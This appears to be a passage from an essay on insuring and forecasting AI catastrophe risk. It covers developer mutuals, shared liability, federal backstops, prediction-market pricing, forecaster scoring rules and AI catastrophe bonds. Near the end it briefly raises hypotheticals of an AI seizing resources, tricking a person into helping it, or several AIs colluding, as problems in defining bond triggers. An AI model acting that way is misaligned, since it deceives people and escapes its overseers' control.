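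Developers would also look for ways around the mandate. A large company can set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly explored doing so. A captive that keeps all the risk doesn't transfer any of it, because the parent's own money pays the claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore opposes letting pure captives satisfy the mandate. It proposes that governments encourage developers to insure one another and, if they don't, threaten to make insurers offer cover through a joint underwriting association. Such an association would give developers somewhere to buy cover, but it wouldn't make the probability of harm easier to estimate.

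### A pool owned by the developers

In a mutual, the members own the insurer and so insure each other. American nuclear operators own one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants. Trout and colleagues propose a similar mutual for frontier developers and expect ordinary insurers to contribute expertise but not most of the money. The developers could inspect each other's safety practices and jointly fund safety research, which each would otherwise prefer to leave to its competitors.

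The pool pays for a member's covered loss, either first or after the member's own insurance runs out, up to the total of what it has saved and what it can still collect from members. How much forecasting it needs depends on when it collects. If it relies on premiums paid in advance and sets them at a tenth of what they should be, it will eventually run out of money. If it can bill members after a loss, as the nuclear scheme does, it can start without a probability estimate and needs to know only the size of the bill and who can pay it.

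It is harder to guarantee that members of a pool can pay their share in AI than in nuclear power, because 95 reactors can split a bill but there are only a few frontier AI developers. Five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a collapse of confidence and a sell-off of AI shares, so the disaster could also leave every member short of cash just when the bill is due.

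Pools can also serve the businesses that use AI. Leung and colleagues think member-owned insurers are plausible in sectors whose companies use AI in similar ways. The members would keep their routine losses within the group and buy reinsurance for the large ones. A pool of insurers, like those several countries created for terrorism, would spread losses more widely, but Leung and colleagues point out that membership is hard to define when companies in almost every industry use AI.

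### Making the other developers pay the remainder

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that a developer that causes a catastrophe should pay until its money runs out, after which the rest of the industry must cover the shortfall, up to the limit of what it can afford. The idea comes from American guaranty funds, which make surviving insurers pay the claims of an insolvent one. Developers wouldn't have to form a mutual, though Friedman expects they might do so to protect themselves.

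Friedman would divide the shortfall according to each firm's riskiness, using a formula that might combine computing power, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI. Suppose a catastrophe costs $30 billion, the developer at fault can pay $10 billion, and the formula gives the three other firms weights of 5, 3 and 2. They split the remaining $20 billion, paying $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. The formula has to compare the firms' risks with one another, but it doesn't require anyone to know how large those risks are. The shares would be the same if every firm were twice as likely to cause a catastrophe as anyone had thought.

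Friedman argues that safer firms would owe less and so would have a reason to become safer. But the suggested inputs (computing power, parameters and revenue) mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before. A better formula would have to include evidence about safety, such as audit results, and firms would probably fight over that evidence because billions of dollars would depend on it.

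An obvious objection is that a firm will take more risks if its competitors have to pay for the harm it causes. Friedman replies that the firm at fault would have to spend everything it has first, so it would be no better off than under ordinary liability, where the public bears the losses the firm can't cover. That seems right as long as the firm really does have to go bankrupt. But Friedman also considers rescuing a firm that is close to an important safety breakthrough, and developers might then compete to look too valuable to lose. One suggested safeguard is to treat the other firms' payments as loans that the rescued firm must repay.

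The scheme also depends on courts holding the first developer liable. If a court finds that nobody was legally responsible, there is no unpaid judgment to share.

### Money posted in advance

A regulator could make developers prove beforehand that they can pay for harm. Under the second layer of Price-Anderson, each nuclear reactor owner must already show every year that it has a guarantee for its share of a future bill. The guarantee can be a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan arrangement, government securities held in escrow, or a certified financial statement showing that the owner could raise the cash within three months. If an owner still fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on its behalf, take a claim over its property and eventually suspend or terminate its licence.

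Escrow and surety bonds differ in who bears the loss. With escrow, the developer sets aside its own money, so no risk moves to anyone else, but victims are more likely to be compensated and the developer can't avoid the cost by going bankrupt. With a surety bond, a separate company pays if the developer fails to, then tries to recover the money from the developer, so the risk it bears is mostly that the developer defaults.

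A regulator that requires escrow has to choose a sum but doesn't have to estimate a probability, while a surety company has to estimate the chance that the developer will both owe money and fail to pay it. Either guarantee can be expensive. A developer that puts $1 billion of government securities in escrow keeps the interest, but if it could earn ten percentage points more by investing the money in its business, the escrow costs it $100 million a year. That cost is the same for a careful developer as for a reckless one, although the reckless one is more likely to lose the $1 billion as well.

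### Adding a federal backstop

Three recent proposals put a government backstop above private payers. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* set out a three-tier scheme in April 2025. Trout and colleagues sketched their proposal in July 2026, and CSIS followed with its own in September.

| Scheme | Pays first | Pays next | Pays above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Private insurers, up to $500 million | Owners of all large reactors, up to about $15.8 billion | Whatever Congress decides |
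| TRIA | Each insurer, up to its deductible | Government 80%, insurer 20% | Nobody under the programme, once total losses reach $100 billion |
| Stetler | Developers' compulsory private insurance | An industry pool, for recurring losses that are not catastrophic | Federally backed reinsurance |
| Trout and colleagues | Traditional insurers | A mutual of developers, perhaps with catastrophe bonds and shared residual liability | Government |
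| CSIS | Private cover, roughly $500 million | An industry-funded pool, in the low tens of billions | Federal government |

Stetler's pool absorbs recurring losses, whereas the nuclear pool covers the rare accident that exceeds a site's insurance. If the government covers catastrophic losses beyond private insurance, with no industry layer in between, the other developers have less of their own money at stake in preventing a catastrophe.

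Trout and colleagues also estimate how large a loss the private market can cover. They write that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars "will strain but not exceed private-market capacity". They consider larger losses, such as those from the collapse of critical infrastructure or biological attacks, practically uninsurable without the state, and they accept that nobody can insure against human extinction. This limit depends on the size of a loss and on insurers' capital, not on how likely the loss is.

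The boundary, which is the loss private markets could withstand in a terrible year, is also about a hundred times the $300 million that insurers reportedly agreed to risk on a single AI developer, OpenAI. Trout and colleagues think insurance for businesses using AI agents could reach billions of dollars per customer by 2030, but only if insurers share data and agree on standards.

CSIS credits the amounts in its proposal to Trout and colleagues, but they give $500 million and about $13 billion as the layers of the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme and describe the proportions of their own AI scheme as illustrative. The CSIS amounts are best read as an adaptation of Price-Anderson rather than an estimate of what AI catastrophes would cost. CSIS says the order of the layers matters more than the precise figures. It wants federal money to come after the industry's own, so that developers and insurers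 keep a financial stake in preventing losses.

Defining the event that releases the federal money may be harder. Nuclear accidents happen at known sites under one regulator, but a defective AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries. CSIS wants the law to specify which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies them. It cites the drugmaker Merck as a warning. Merck and its insurers disputed whether an act-of-war exclusion applied to roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and settled only in January 2024.

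### Paying victims without a good forecast

Neither American law charges for catastrophic risk based on a forecast. Price-Anderson's second layer costs every large reactor the same amount, whatever its age, design or safety record. The government adjusts the maximum for inflation every five years. A plant made up of six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor, a political choice that means its owner would owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Under TRIA, the government charges insurers nothing in advance for its promise.

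Charges that don't match the risk can still compensate victims, provided that they raise enough money and the people who owe it can pay. But they shift costs from dangerous firms to careful ones and weaken the incentive to take care.

Suppose ten developers agree to split the cost of any $10 billion catastrophe equally. Nine have a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and the tenth has a 1% chance. The total expected loss is $190 million a year, or $19 million per firm. Each lower-risk firm bears $9 million more than the expected loss it creates, and the higher-risk firm bears $81 million less. This cross-subsidy would exist even if everyone knew the exact probabilities, because the equal split doesn't depend on them.

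Suppose the dangerous developer could halve its risk by spending $30 million a year on testing. That would cut the expected loss by $50 million, so the testing is worth doing, and a developer that paid for all of its own risk would do it. In the pool, the developer saves only a tenth of the $50 million, or $5 million, so it has no financial reason to test.

The other nine firms together save $45 million if the testing goes ahead, which is more than the testing costs, so they have a reason to insist on it or even pay for it. This is the peer pressure that Friedman and Trout and colleagues hope for, and it's a serious reply to the worry about deterrence. But no single firm saves enough to pay for the testing alone, and each would prefer that the others press for it. A mutual with the right to inspect and expel members could solve this problem more easily than nine separate companies. The firms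 would also need to be able to tell which of them is dangerous, so some forecasting becomes useful again, though ranking the firms by risk might be enough.

A limit on the industry's total bill weakens deterrence further, because developers don't pay for damage above it. The Congressional Research Service compares the nuclear limit with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation and damages to the public exceeded $90 billion. The limit for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion. Critics call this gap a subsidy to nuclear power. Supporters answer that the scheme gives victims an assured source of money, while suing a bankrupt company might take longer or get them nothing. Both sides are right, because the law made compensation more dependable by limiting what the industry has to pay.

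CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents before the government commits federal money, and says that a backstop created without loss data would be "authorized in the dark". Congress created the nuclear scheme that way in 1957, when commercial nuclear power had almost no accident record. A government can pay claims without loss data, but taxpayers can't know how much risk they have accepted or what they should charge for it.

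CSIS also argues that if private insurers can handle AI losses, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But the backstop would have an expected cost as long as a loss large enough to trigger it were possible. For example, a $20 billion federal layer with a 0.5% chance of paying out in full each year would have an expected cost of $100 million a year, even though taxpayers would pay nothing in 199 years out of 200. Unless the government charged for this protection, developers and their insurers would receive it for free.

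## Proposals that produce a probability

A government that wanted to charge for a $20 billion backstop would need to estimate how likely the backstop was to pay out. It could get an estimate from people who bet on whether an AI disaster will happen, from forecasters who state a probability, or from insurers who study a disaster scenario without covering it. None of these methods would compensate victims, except those who had won a bet on the disaster.

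### When a market price is an average belief

People often read a price of 5 cents on a $1 prediction market contract as a 5% probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, set out conditions under which the price exactly equals the traders' average belief. Their traders have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. A trader with wealth y who believes that the probability is q will buy

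x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts at a price of π, and a negative x means selling. Purchases must equal sales. If rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs, that happens only when π is the average of everyone's q.

Suppose three traders have $1,000 each and put the chance of an AI outage at 1%, 2% and 6%. The price settles at 3 cents. The third trader buys about 1,031 contracts for $31, and the other two sell them. If the third trader has $10,000 instead, the price rises to 5.25 cents, because it is an average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth.

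The event must also affect the traders' wealth only through the bet. An AI catastrophe that made many traders poorer would break this condition and, as with insurance, push the price above their average belief.

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed instead that traders don't mind risk and so bet their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief. At 5 cents, a dollar buys 20 contracts on the event but only about one against it, so supply and demand balance when 5% of traders think the event is likelier than the price suggests and 95% think it is less likely. Their beliefs could be close to the price or far from it, so at a price of π the average belief can be anywhere between π² and 2π − π².

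| Price | Lowest possible average belief | Highest possible average belief | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| 5 cents | 0.25% | 9.75% | 39 |
| 1 cent | 0.01% | 1.99% | 199 |

Manski calls prices near zero very informative because the range of mean trader beliefs consistent with such a price is narrow in percentage points. For an insurer or a regulator, the ratio between the top and bottom of that range matters more, because expected loss is proportional to probability.

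Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that hardly anyone bets everything they own. When they modeled traders with ordinary risk aversion and moderately varied beliefs, the price was usually within about one percentage point of the average belief. This is a good answer for elections but a weaker one for rare disasters, because the gaps were largest at prices near $0 and $1, and an error of one percentage point could double a 1% probability or reduce it to zero.

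Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's argument a red herring because the case for prediction markets is that their prices predict events, not that they match average beliefs. This objection is fair where people can compare prices with outcomes.

### Cheap contracts are often too expensive

Studies that compare market prices with outcomes often find a favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely events happen less often than their prices imply and likely events happen more often. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined over 300,000 prices on Kalshi, an American prediction market, from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average. At that rate of loss, a price of 5 cents would correspond to a probability of about 2%.

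The pattern is less clear on Polymarket, a large rival. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, though the margin of error included zero. Weighting every contract equally reduced the loss to 6.3%. Grouping related contracts, such as those on each candidate in an election, and weighting every group equally turned the loss into a 4.1% gain. These studies therefore don't provide a standard correction that could be applied to a new contract on an AI disaster.

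Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the Kalshi results by assuming a small error in traders' beliefs. In their preferred model, the average trader's estimate lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. A true probability of 10% becomes an estimate of 13.6%, which is tolerable, but a true 1% becomes 5.4%. They fitted the model to broad price bands, so the second figure is an extrapolation. Still, an error too small to matter for most questions could make the estimate for a rare disaster several times too high.

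Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, also found that Kalshi traders bet too much on "Yes" in markets that mostly settle "No". A market on a rare disaster would almost certainly be one of these. Professional investors could profit by betting against these traders, but Bürgi and colleagues suggest the markets may be too small to attract them. Even in the busiest tenth of Kalshi's markets, total trading averaged only about $526,000 per market.

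Fees also take a larger share of the price on cheap contracts. During the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer at price π a fee of 0.07π(1 − π) dollars per contract, rounding the total up to the next cent. Before rounding, the fee was 3.5% of the purchase price at 50 cents and about 7% at 1 cent. With rounding, someone who bought a single 1-cent contract paid another cent in fees. Polymarket's *Trading Fee Schedule* lists a much lower rate of 0.10%, but with a minimum of a tenth of a cent per trade, which is 10% of the price of one 1-cent contract. Starting from a model in which price equals probability, Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* finds that equal trading fees on both sides preserve this equality, while fees on winnings generally don't.

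The minimum price step also prevents markets from pricing very unlikely events accurately. All the Kalshi trades in the study were at whole numbers of cents, from 1 to 99. On that scale, the lowest price for a contract on an event with a 0.1% chance is 1 cent, ten times its probability, and the next price up is 2 cents. Exchanges can fix this fairly easily by allowing smaller steps. Kalshi's documentation now includes an example of a trade at 5.5 cents, although the example on Polymarket's developer page *Get tick size by path parameter* still uses a step of 1 cent.

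### A 1% chance that takes ten years to settle

Locking up money for years can distort a contract's price far more than fees do. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI disaster happens within ten years, the true probability is 1%, and everyone knows it. The exchange pays no interest, but traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, so a dollar invested there today would become $1.48 by the time the contract settles.

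The "Yes" contract is worth 1 cent divided by 1.48, or about 0.7 cents. The "No" contract, which pays $1 if there is no disaster, is worth 99 cents divided by 1.48, or about 67 cents. Because the two prices add up to $1, nobody has a reason to buy "No" until "Yes" costs at least 33 cents. Between 0.7 and 33 cents, people who know the true probability do better by not trading.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, give the general rule. If money grows by a factor of b before the contract settles, a trader stays out when

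1 − (1 − π)b < q < πb.

At a price of 20 cents and with b at 1.48, anyone who puts the probability of the disaster anywhere from zero to about 30% would expect to earn more from a savings account than from betting either way. That includes someone certain that the disaster won't happen. The price could therefore stay at 20 cents with no informed trader willing to correct it.

Real traders can sell before the contract settles, so prices needn't be this far off. But Page and Clemen found the expected bias in data on more than 500,000 trades across 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably accurate close to settlement, while contracts on unlikely events further in the future were overpriced.

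A Polymarket contract shows the effect within a single year. Traders put about $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reported that those who bet against it earned 5.5%. That gain means "No" cost about 95 cents and "Yes" about 5 cents. *Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year*, an online essay, notes that "Yes" could trade above zero even if the contract were certain to settle "No", if traders expected to want their cash later in the year.

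The obvious remedy is to pay interest. If the rate matched what traders could earn elsewhere, the problem in the ten-year example would disappear. Polymarket pays 4% a year on positions in certain markets, explicitly to keep long-term prices accurate, but it can change the rate at any time. At 4%, traders who could earn 5% elsewhere still wouldn't bet against the disaster until "Yes" cost about 10 cents.

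*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested paying interest in simulated markets with AI models as traders. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had found in real markets. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. These results are encouraging for ordinary questions, but a 0.72-point bias is still large for an event with a 1% probability, and a two-year result may not hold over ten years. Kalshi began paying interest only in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so there isn't yet enough evidence from real long-term markets to settle the matter.

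### Paying forecasters for accuracy

A government could avoid tying up money by asking people for probabilities directly. Manski prefers surveys because they can include people who don't trade and show how much respondents disagree. This approach doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked traders to state their beliefs each time they traded on geopolitical events. When suitably combined, these beliefs were at least as accurate as the market prices.

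To reward honest answers, a survey needs a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is

(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes p and reports f expects a score of

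p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on f, and the second is smallest when f = p, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For the cloud outage with a 2% chance, a forecaster who reports 2% expects a score of 0.0196, and one who reports 12% expects 0.0296.

The incentive becomes very weak for rarer events. Suppose a tournament pays each forecaster $100 minus $100 times their Brier score. Someone who believes 1% but reports 0.1% loses less than one cent on average. If 1% were correct, an insurer using the 0.1% figure would charge a tenth of the expected loss, and the expected difference in scores would reach two standard errors only after about 2,000 independent questions. A logarithmic score penalises the error more heavily, but the organisers would still have to wait for some of the rare events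 to happen.

The Brier score gives forecasters the wrong incentive on human extinction. They can collect a payment only if people survive, in which case their score is f², where f is the probability of extinction they reported. Lower scores are better, so a selfish forecaster should report zero, however likely they think extinction is.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes two ways to approach long-range questions. One is to forecast earlier events that should correlate with the final outcome. The other is to rely on people with good records on short-term forecasts, assuming their skill carries over to long-term ones. Both replace the missing evidence with an assumption about how the near future relates to the distant one.

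### Scoring answers without waiting for the outcome

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In a simple version, the organisers recruit two panels of skilled forecasters, keep them apart, and pay each member according to how close their forecast is to the other panel's median. If members expect the other panel to be well informed and to take the question seriously, their best guess at its median is usually their best guess at the truth. When Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions with known answers, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes.

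The weakness is that the panels can agree for bad reasons. If everyone knows that AI researchers usually say 10%, a forecaster who privately believes 1% may earn more by reporting 10%. Even honest forecasters could share a mistake that this kind of payment would not expose.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, tries to reward honest minority opinions. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of the others will choose each one. A respondent who picks answer k scores

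ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(zⱼ / xⱼ).

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who chose answer k, yₖ is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions of that share, and zⱼ is the respondent's own prediction of the share for each answer j. The weight α sets how much the predictions count. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

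Suppose a survey asks experts whether the chance of an AI disaster this century is above 5%. 40% of respondents say yes and 60% say no, while the geometric means of their predictions of these shares are 25% for yes and 74% for no. (Geometric means needn't add up to 100%.) With α at 1, two of the experts would score as follows.

| Expert | Predicted share saying yes | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
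|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | 30% | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| Says no | 10% | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.52 |

"Yes" scores higher here, although fewer people chose it, because it is more popular than people expected. Honest answers tend to score well because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will, on average, expect more people to agree than the rest of the group predicts, and so will expect the honest answer to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that truth-telling is an equilibrium in a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and interpret evidence in the same way. Experts on AI risk are unlikely to fit that description well. The score also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so a group of experts misled by the same bad argument could all do well.

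### The existential risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group, and later worked in mixed teams. The organisers also rewarded them for writing persuasive arguments.

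*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction included a fall in the population to below 5,000. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

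Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates. Neither group's record shows who was right, because the superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a year or so, and the AI experts had no comparable record. Selection may also explain part of the gap, since people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to become experts on that danger.

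In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. That counts against the superforecasters' view of AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. People's short-term accuracy also had no clear relationship with how much long-term risk they expected, so the institute couldn't use it to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

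The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys several hundred people repeatedly to track how their opinions change. The first results, from late 2025, showed far more agreement between experts and superforecasters on the next few years of AI, though the experts expected faster progress where the two groups differed. In one question, respondents predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, for example by outperforming any human software engineer. The average expert predicted 23%. This method makes it possible to score forecasts on a vague question, but against the panel's later opinion rather than an objective outcome.

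### Asking insurers without buying cover

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to use insurers' expertise on AI without making them sell any cover. They would copy the data calls of the federal terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia, and a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers in the relevant lines must take part, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

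A data call measures the size of a loss, not its probability. Insurers have to assume that the plane hits the data centres and then estimate the loss. If they estimate $50 billion, the expected loss could be $5 million a year or $5 billion, depending on whether the yearly chance is 0.01% or 10%. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that the exercise would calm exaggerated fears because underwriters play down the least plausible catastrophes, but insurers can't play down a scenario they have to take as given. The exercise could still be useful, since a government designing a backstop needs to know how large the losses might be, and might also learn which precautions would reduce them.

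An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), proposes a process that adds the missing probability. An agency would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Underwriters would estimate the catastrophe's probability and cost, and update their estimates as real events occurred. The agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the story, and then begin again with a new one. Repeating the exercise would gradually lead people to try to estimate disasters that nobody had imagined before. *Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the storytellers and the underwriters independent of each other.

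Adding detail to a scenario makes its cost easier to estimate but its probability harder. An insurer can't estimate the damage from a bomb without knowing where it explodes, yet the chance of a bomb at one street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, even if the chance of some bomb in some city is considerable. The agency would need to turn each story into a broader class of disasters, make sure the classes didn't overlap, and allow for disasters it hadn't imagined. Vivid stories can also make people overestimate a probability. The underwriters gained their experience by putting money at risk on other estimates, but they would have no money at risk on these, and nobody would score them on disasters that never happened.

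### Bets that pay before the end of the world

A contract that pays after human extinction is worthless, but two people can still bet on extinction if the sceptic pays first. The pessimist can spend the money now and repays a larger sum if the world survives. In a 2017 bet of this kind, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

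This looks like a bet at even odds, as if Yudkowsky needed to believe that doom was at least 50% likely. But it is also a 13-year loan. If S is the sum paid now, R the repayment, T the number of years and r the yearly return after inflation, the break-even probability of doom is

p = 1 − (S / R)(1 + r)ᵀ.

With S at $100 and R at $200, the break-even probability is 50% if r is zero, 35% if r is 2%, and 6% if r is 5%. A pessimist paying 6% on other debts would come out ahead even if the chance of doom were zero. An observer can therefore learn little about either person's beliefs from the terms without also knowing the rates at which each could invest or borrow elsewhere. Yudkowsky gave another motive, joking that he hoped to use Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to save the world.

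The sceptic also has to trust the pessimist to repay. If r is zero and Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would default if the world survived, he should have taken the bet only if he put the chance of doom below 37.5%, not 50%. Collateral would reduce this risk, but a pessimist who locks away $200 as security for $100 has less to spend before the end, which defeats the purpose of being paid first. The size of such bets is therefore limited by how much sceptics are willing to lend to people who don't expect to live to repay them.

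## Proposals that ask one instrument to do both

Investors in an AI disaster bond would compensate victims if the disaster happened, and the return they demanded might also show how likely they thought it was. The bond can do both jobs only if someone trading it knows something that the existing estimate of the risk leaves out. If investors simply take that estimate and add a loading, subtracting the loading gives back the same estimate. The bond may still be good protection in that case, but its price adds nothing to the forecast.

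### AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds against extreme harm, such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages the power grid. Investors would place their money with a separate legal entity and receive a yearly coupon from the developer. Regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this coverage as a condition of their licence.

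AI Frontiers estimates an expected loss of 2% a year, then adds 4 to 6 times that amount to attract investors:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The market usually calculates the multiple by dividing the whole spread by the expected loss. At an expected loss of 2%, multiples of 4 to 6 would give spreads of 8% to 12%, and coupons of 10% to 14% have multiples of 5 to 7. AI Frontiers bases its range on market data, so it has probably counted the expected loss twice.

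The bigger problem is that the 2% is a guess, not derived from any market or loss record. Someone who saw only a 12% coupon would have to divide it by one plus the added multiple to find the expected loss.

| Multiple added to expected loss | Expected loss implied by a 12% coupon |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 4 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 1.7% |

A multiple of 5 returns the original 2%, but only because 2% and 5 went into the 12% in the first place.

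*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports, from conversations with insurers, that a few might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks for a premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. The insurers would probably offer well under $1 billion in cover, since the article predicts that supply would fail much past $500 million. These prices are also weak evidence about the odds of a catastrophe, because they are informal and insurers dislike the risk for its near-total lack of loss data.

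The suggested size of the bond market is based on an assumed budget for developers. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. With an expected loss of 2%, payouts would average $7 million to $10 million a year. Developers might accept paying much more than the average payout to avoid a ruinous loss, but the cover is far smaller than the tens of billions of dollars that the layered schemes are meant to provide. AI Frontiers calls this amount a floor and says the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

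### A coupon tied to a safety index

AI Frontiers also proposes tying each developer's coupon to its safety practices. An independent body would publish a Catastrophic Risk Index based on audits and dangerous-capability tests like those run by the AI evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research. A developer with a worse score would pay a higher surcharge.

A formula therefore sets part of the coupon. If a developer's score worsens and its surcharge rises by two percentage points, the auditors have changed their minds, but the investors may not have. Somebody also has to decide how many percentage points a worse score should add. That decision is a forecast, because audits and capability tests don't measure the yearly chance of a payout.

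The bond's resale price could still reveal new information. Suppose a bond trades at $100 when the index raises its coupon from 12% to 14%. If the price stays at $100, investors think the extra two points roughly make up for the extra risk. If it falls to $97, they want more than the formula gives them. In the AI Frontiers proposal, developers' disclosures are meant to let investors form independent views like this. But the $3 drop could also mean that investors have less appetite for risk, or that a large holder needed cash that week.

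The case for the index as a deterrent is stronger. Suppose a developer with a $100 million bond does safety work that halves the chance of a total loss from 2% to 1%, and the index reflects this. If investors are paid the expected loss plus a loading of five times that amount, the coupon falls from 12% to 6%. This saves the developer $6 million a year, although expected payouts fall by only $1 million. The loading that makes the coupon a poor forecast therefore increases the reward for safety. That reward may still be far too small. If the catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, the safety work reduces expected harm to society by $100 million a year.

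### What an unsold bond would show

AI Frontiers argues that even a failure to sell these bonds would be informative, because it would signal that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That's one possible explanation, but investors could also agree with the 2% figure and still refuse to buy.

An AI disaster big enough to trigger a catastrophe bond would probably hit technology shares as well, as AI Frontiers acknowledges, so investors would lose money on the bond when they were already poorer. Suppose a one-year bond has a probability p of losing everything, and investors value a dollar k times as much after the disaster. Ignoring ordinary interest, they break even at a coupon of pk / (1 − p). With p at 2% and k at 7, that is 14.3%, so a bond paying 14% would find no buyers, even if everyone agreed on the odds.

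AI Frontiers suggests that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. That would lower k, but the bet loses money whenever the shares rise, and investors would want the coupon to cover those losses. Specialist catastrophe funds may be more willing to buy an AI bond, since they own mostly hurricane and earthquake risk and the bond would diversify their holdings. However, much of their money comes from pension funds, which do own technology shares.

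Vague triggers are probably a bigger obstacle. Leung and colleagues think a market for AI catastrophe bonds hasn't formed because there is no accepted, measurable trigger. A trigger based on a model outage or a developer's withdrawal of a faulty version may not track insured losses closely. AI Frontiers discusses paying out after a court award, after a measured event such as an AI gaining control of resources above some threshold, or after industry-wide AI-related losses pass a set total. It also suggests combining the first two, so that a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court would later confirm who gets it.

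A reader replying to AI Frontiers called the triggers "the hard part" and asked what it would mean for an AI to control resources held under a human's name. The reader also asked how a contract would treat an AI that tricked a person into helping it, or several AIs from different developers working together. Investors need answers because they price the chance that the contract pays. If a catastrophe has a 4% chance and a court would hold the developer liable half the time, the chance of a payout is 2%. If investors can't tell whether courts would do so in 20% of cases or 90%, the chance of a payout could be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.6%, and many would not bid.

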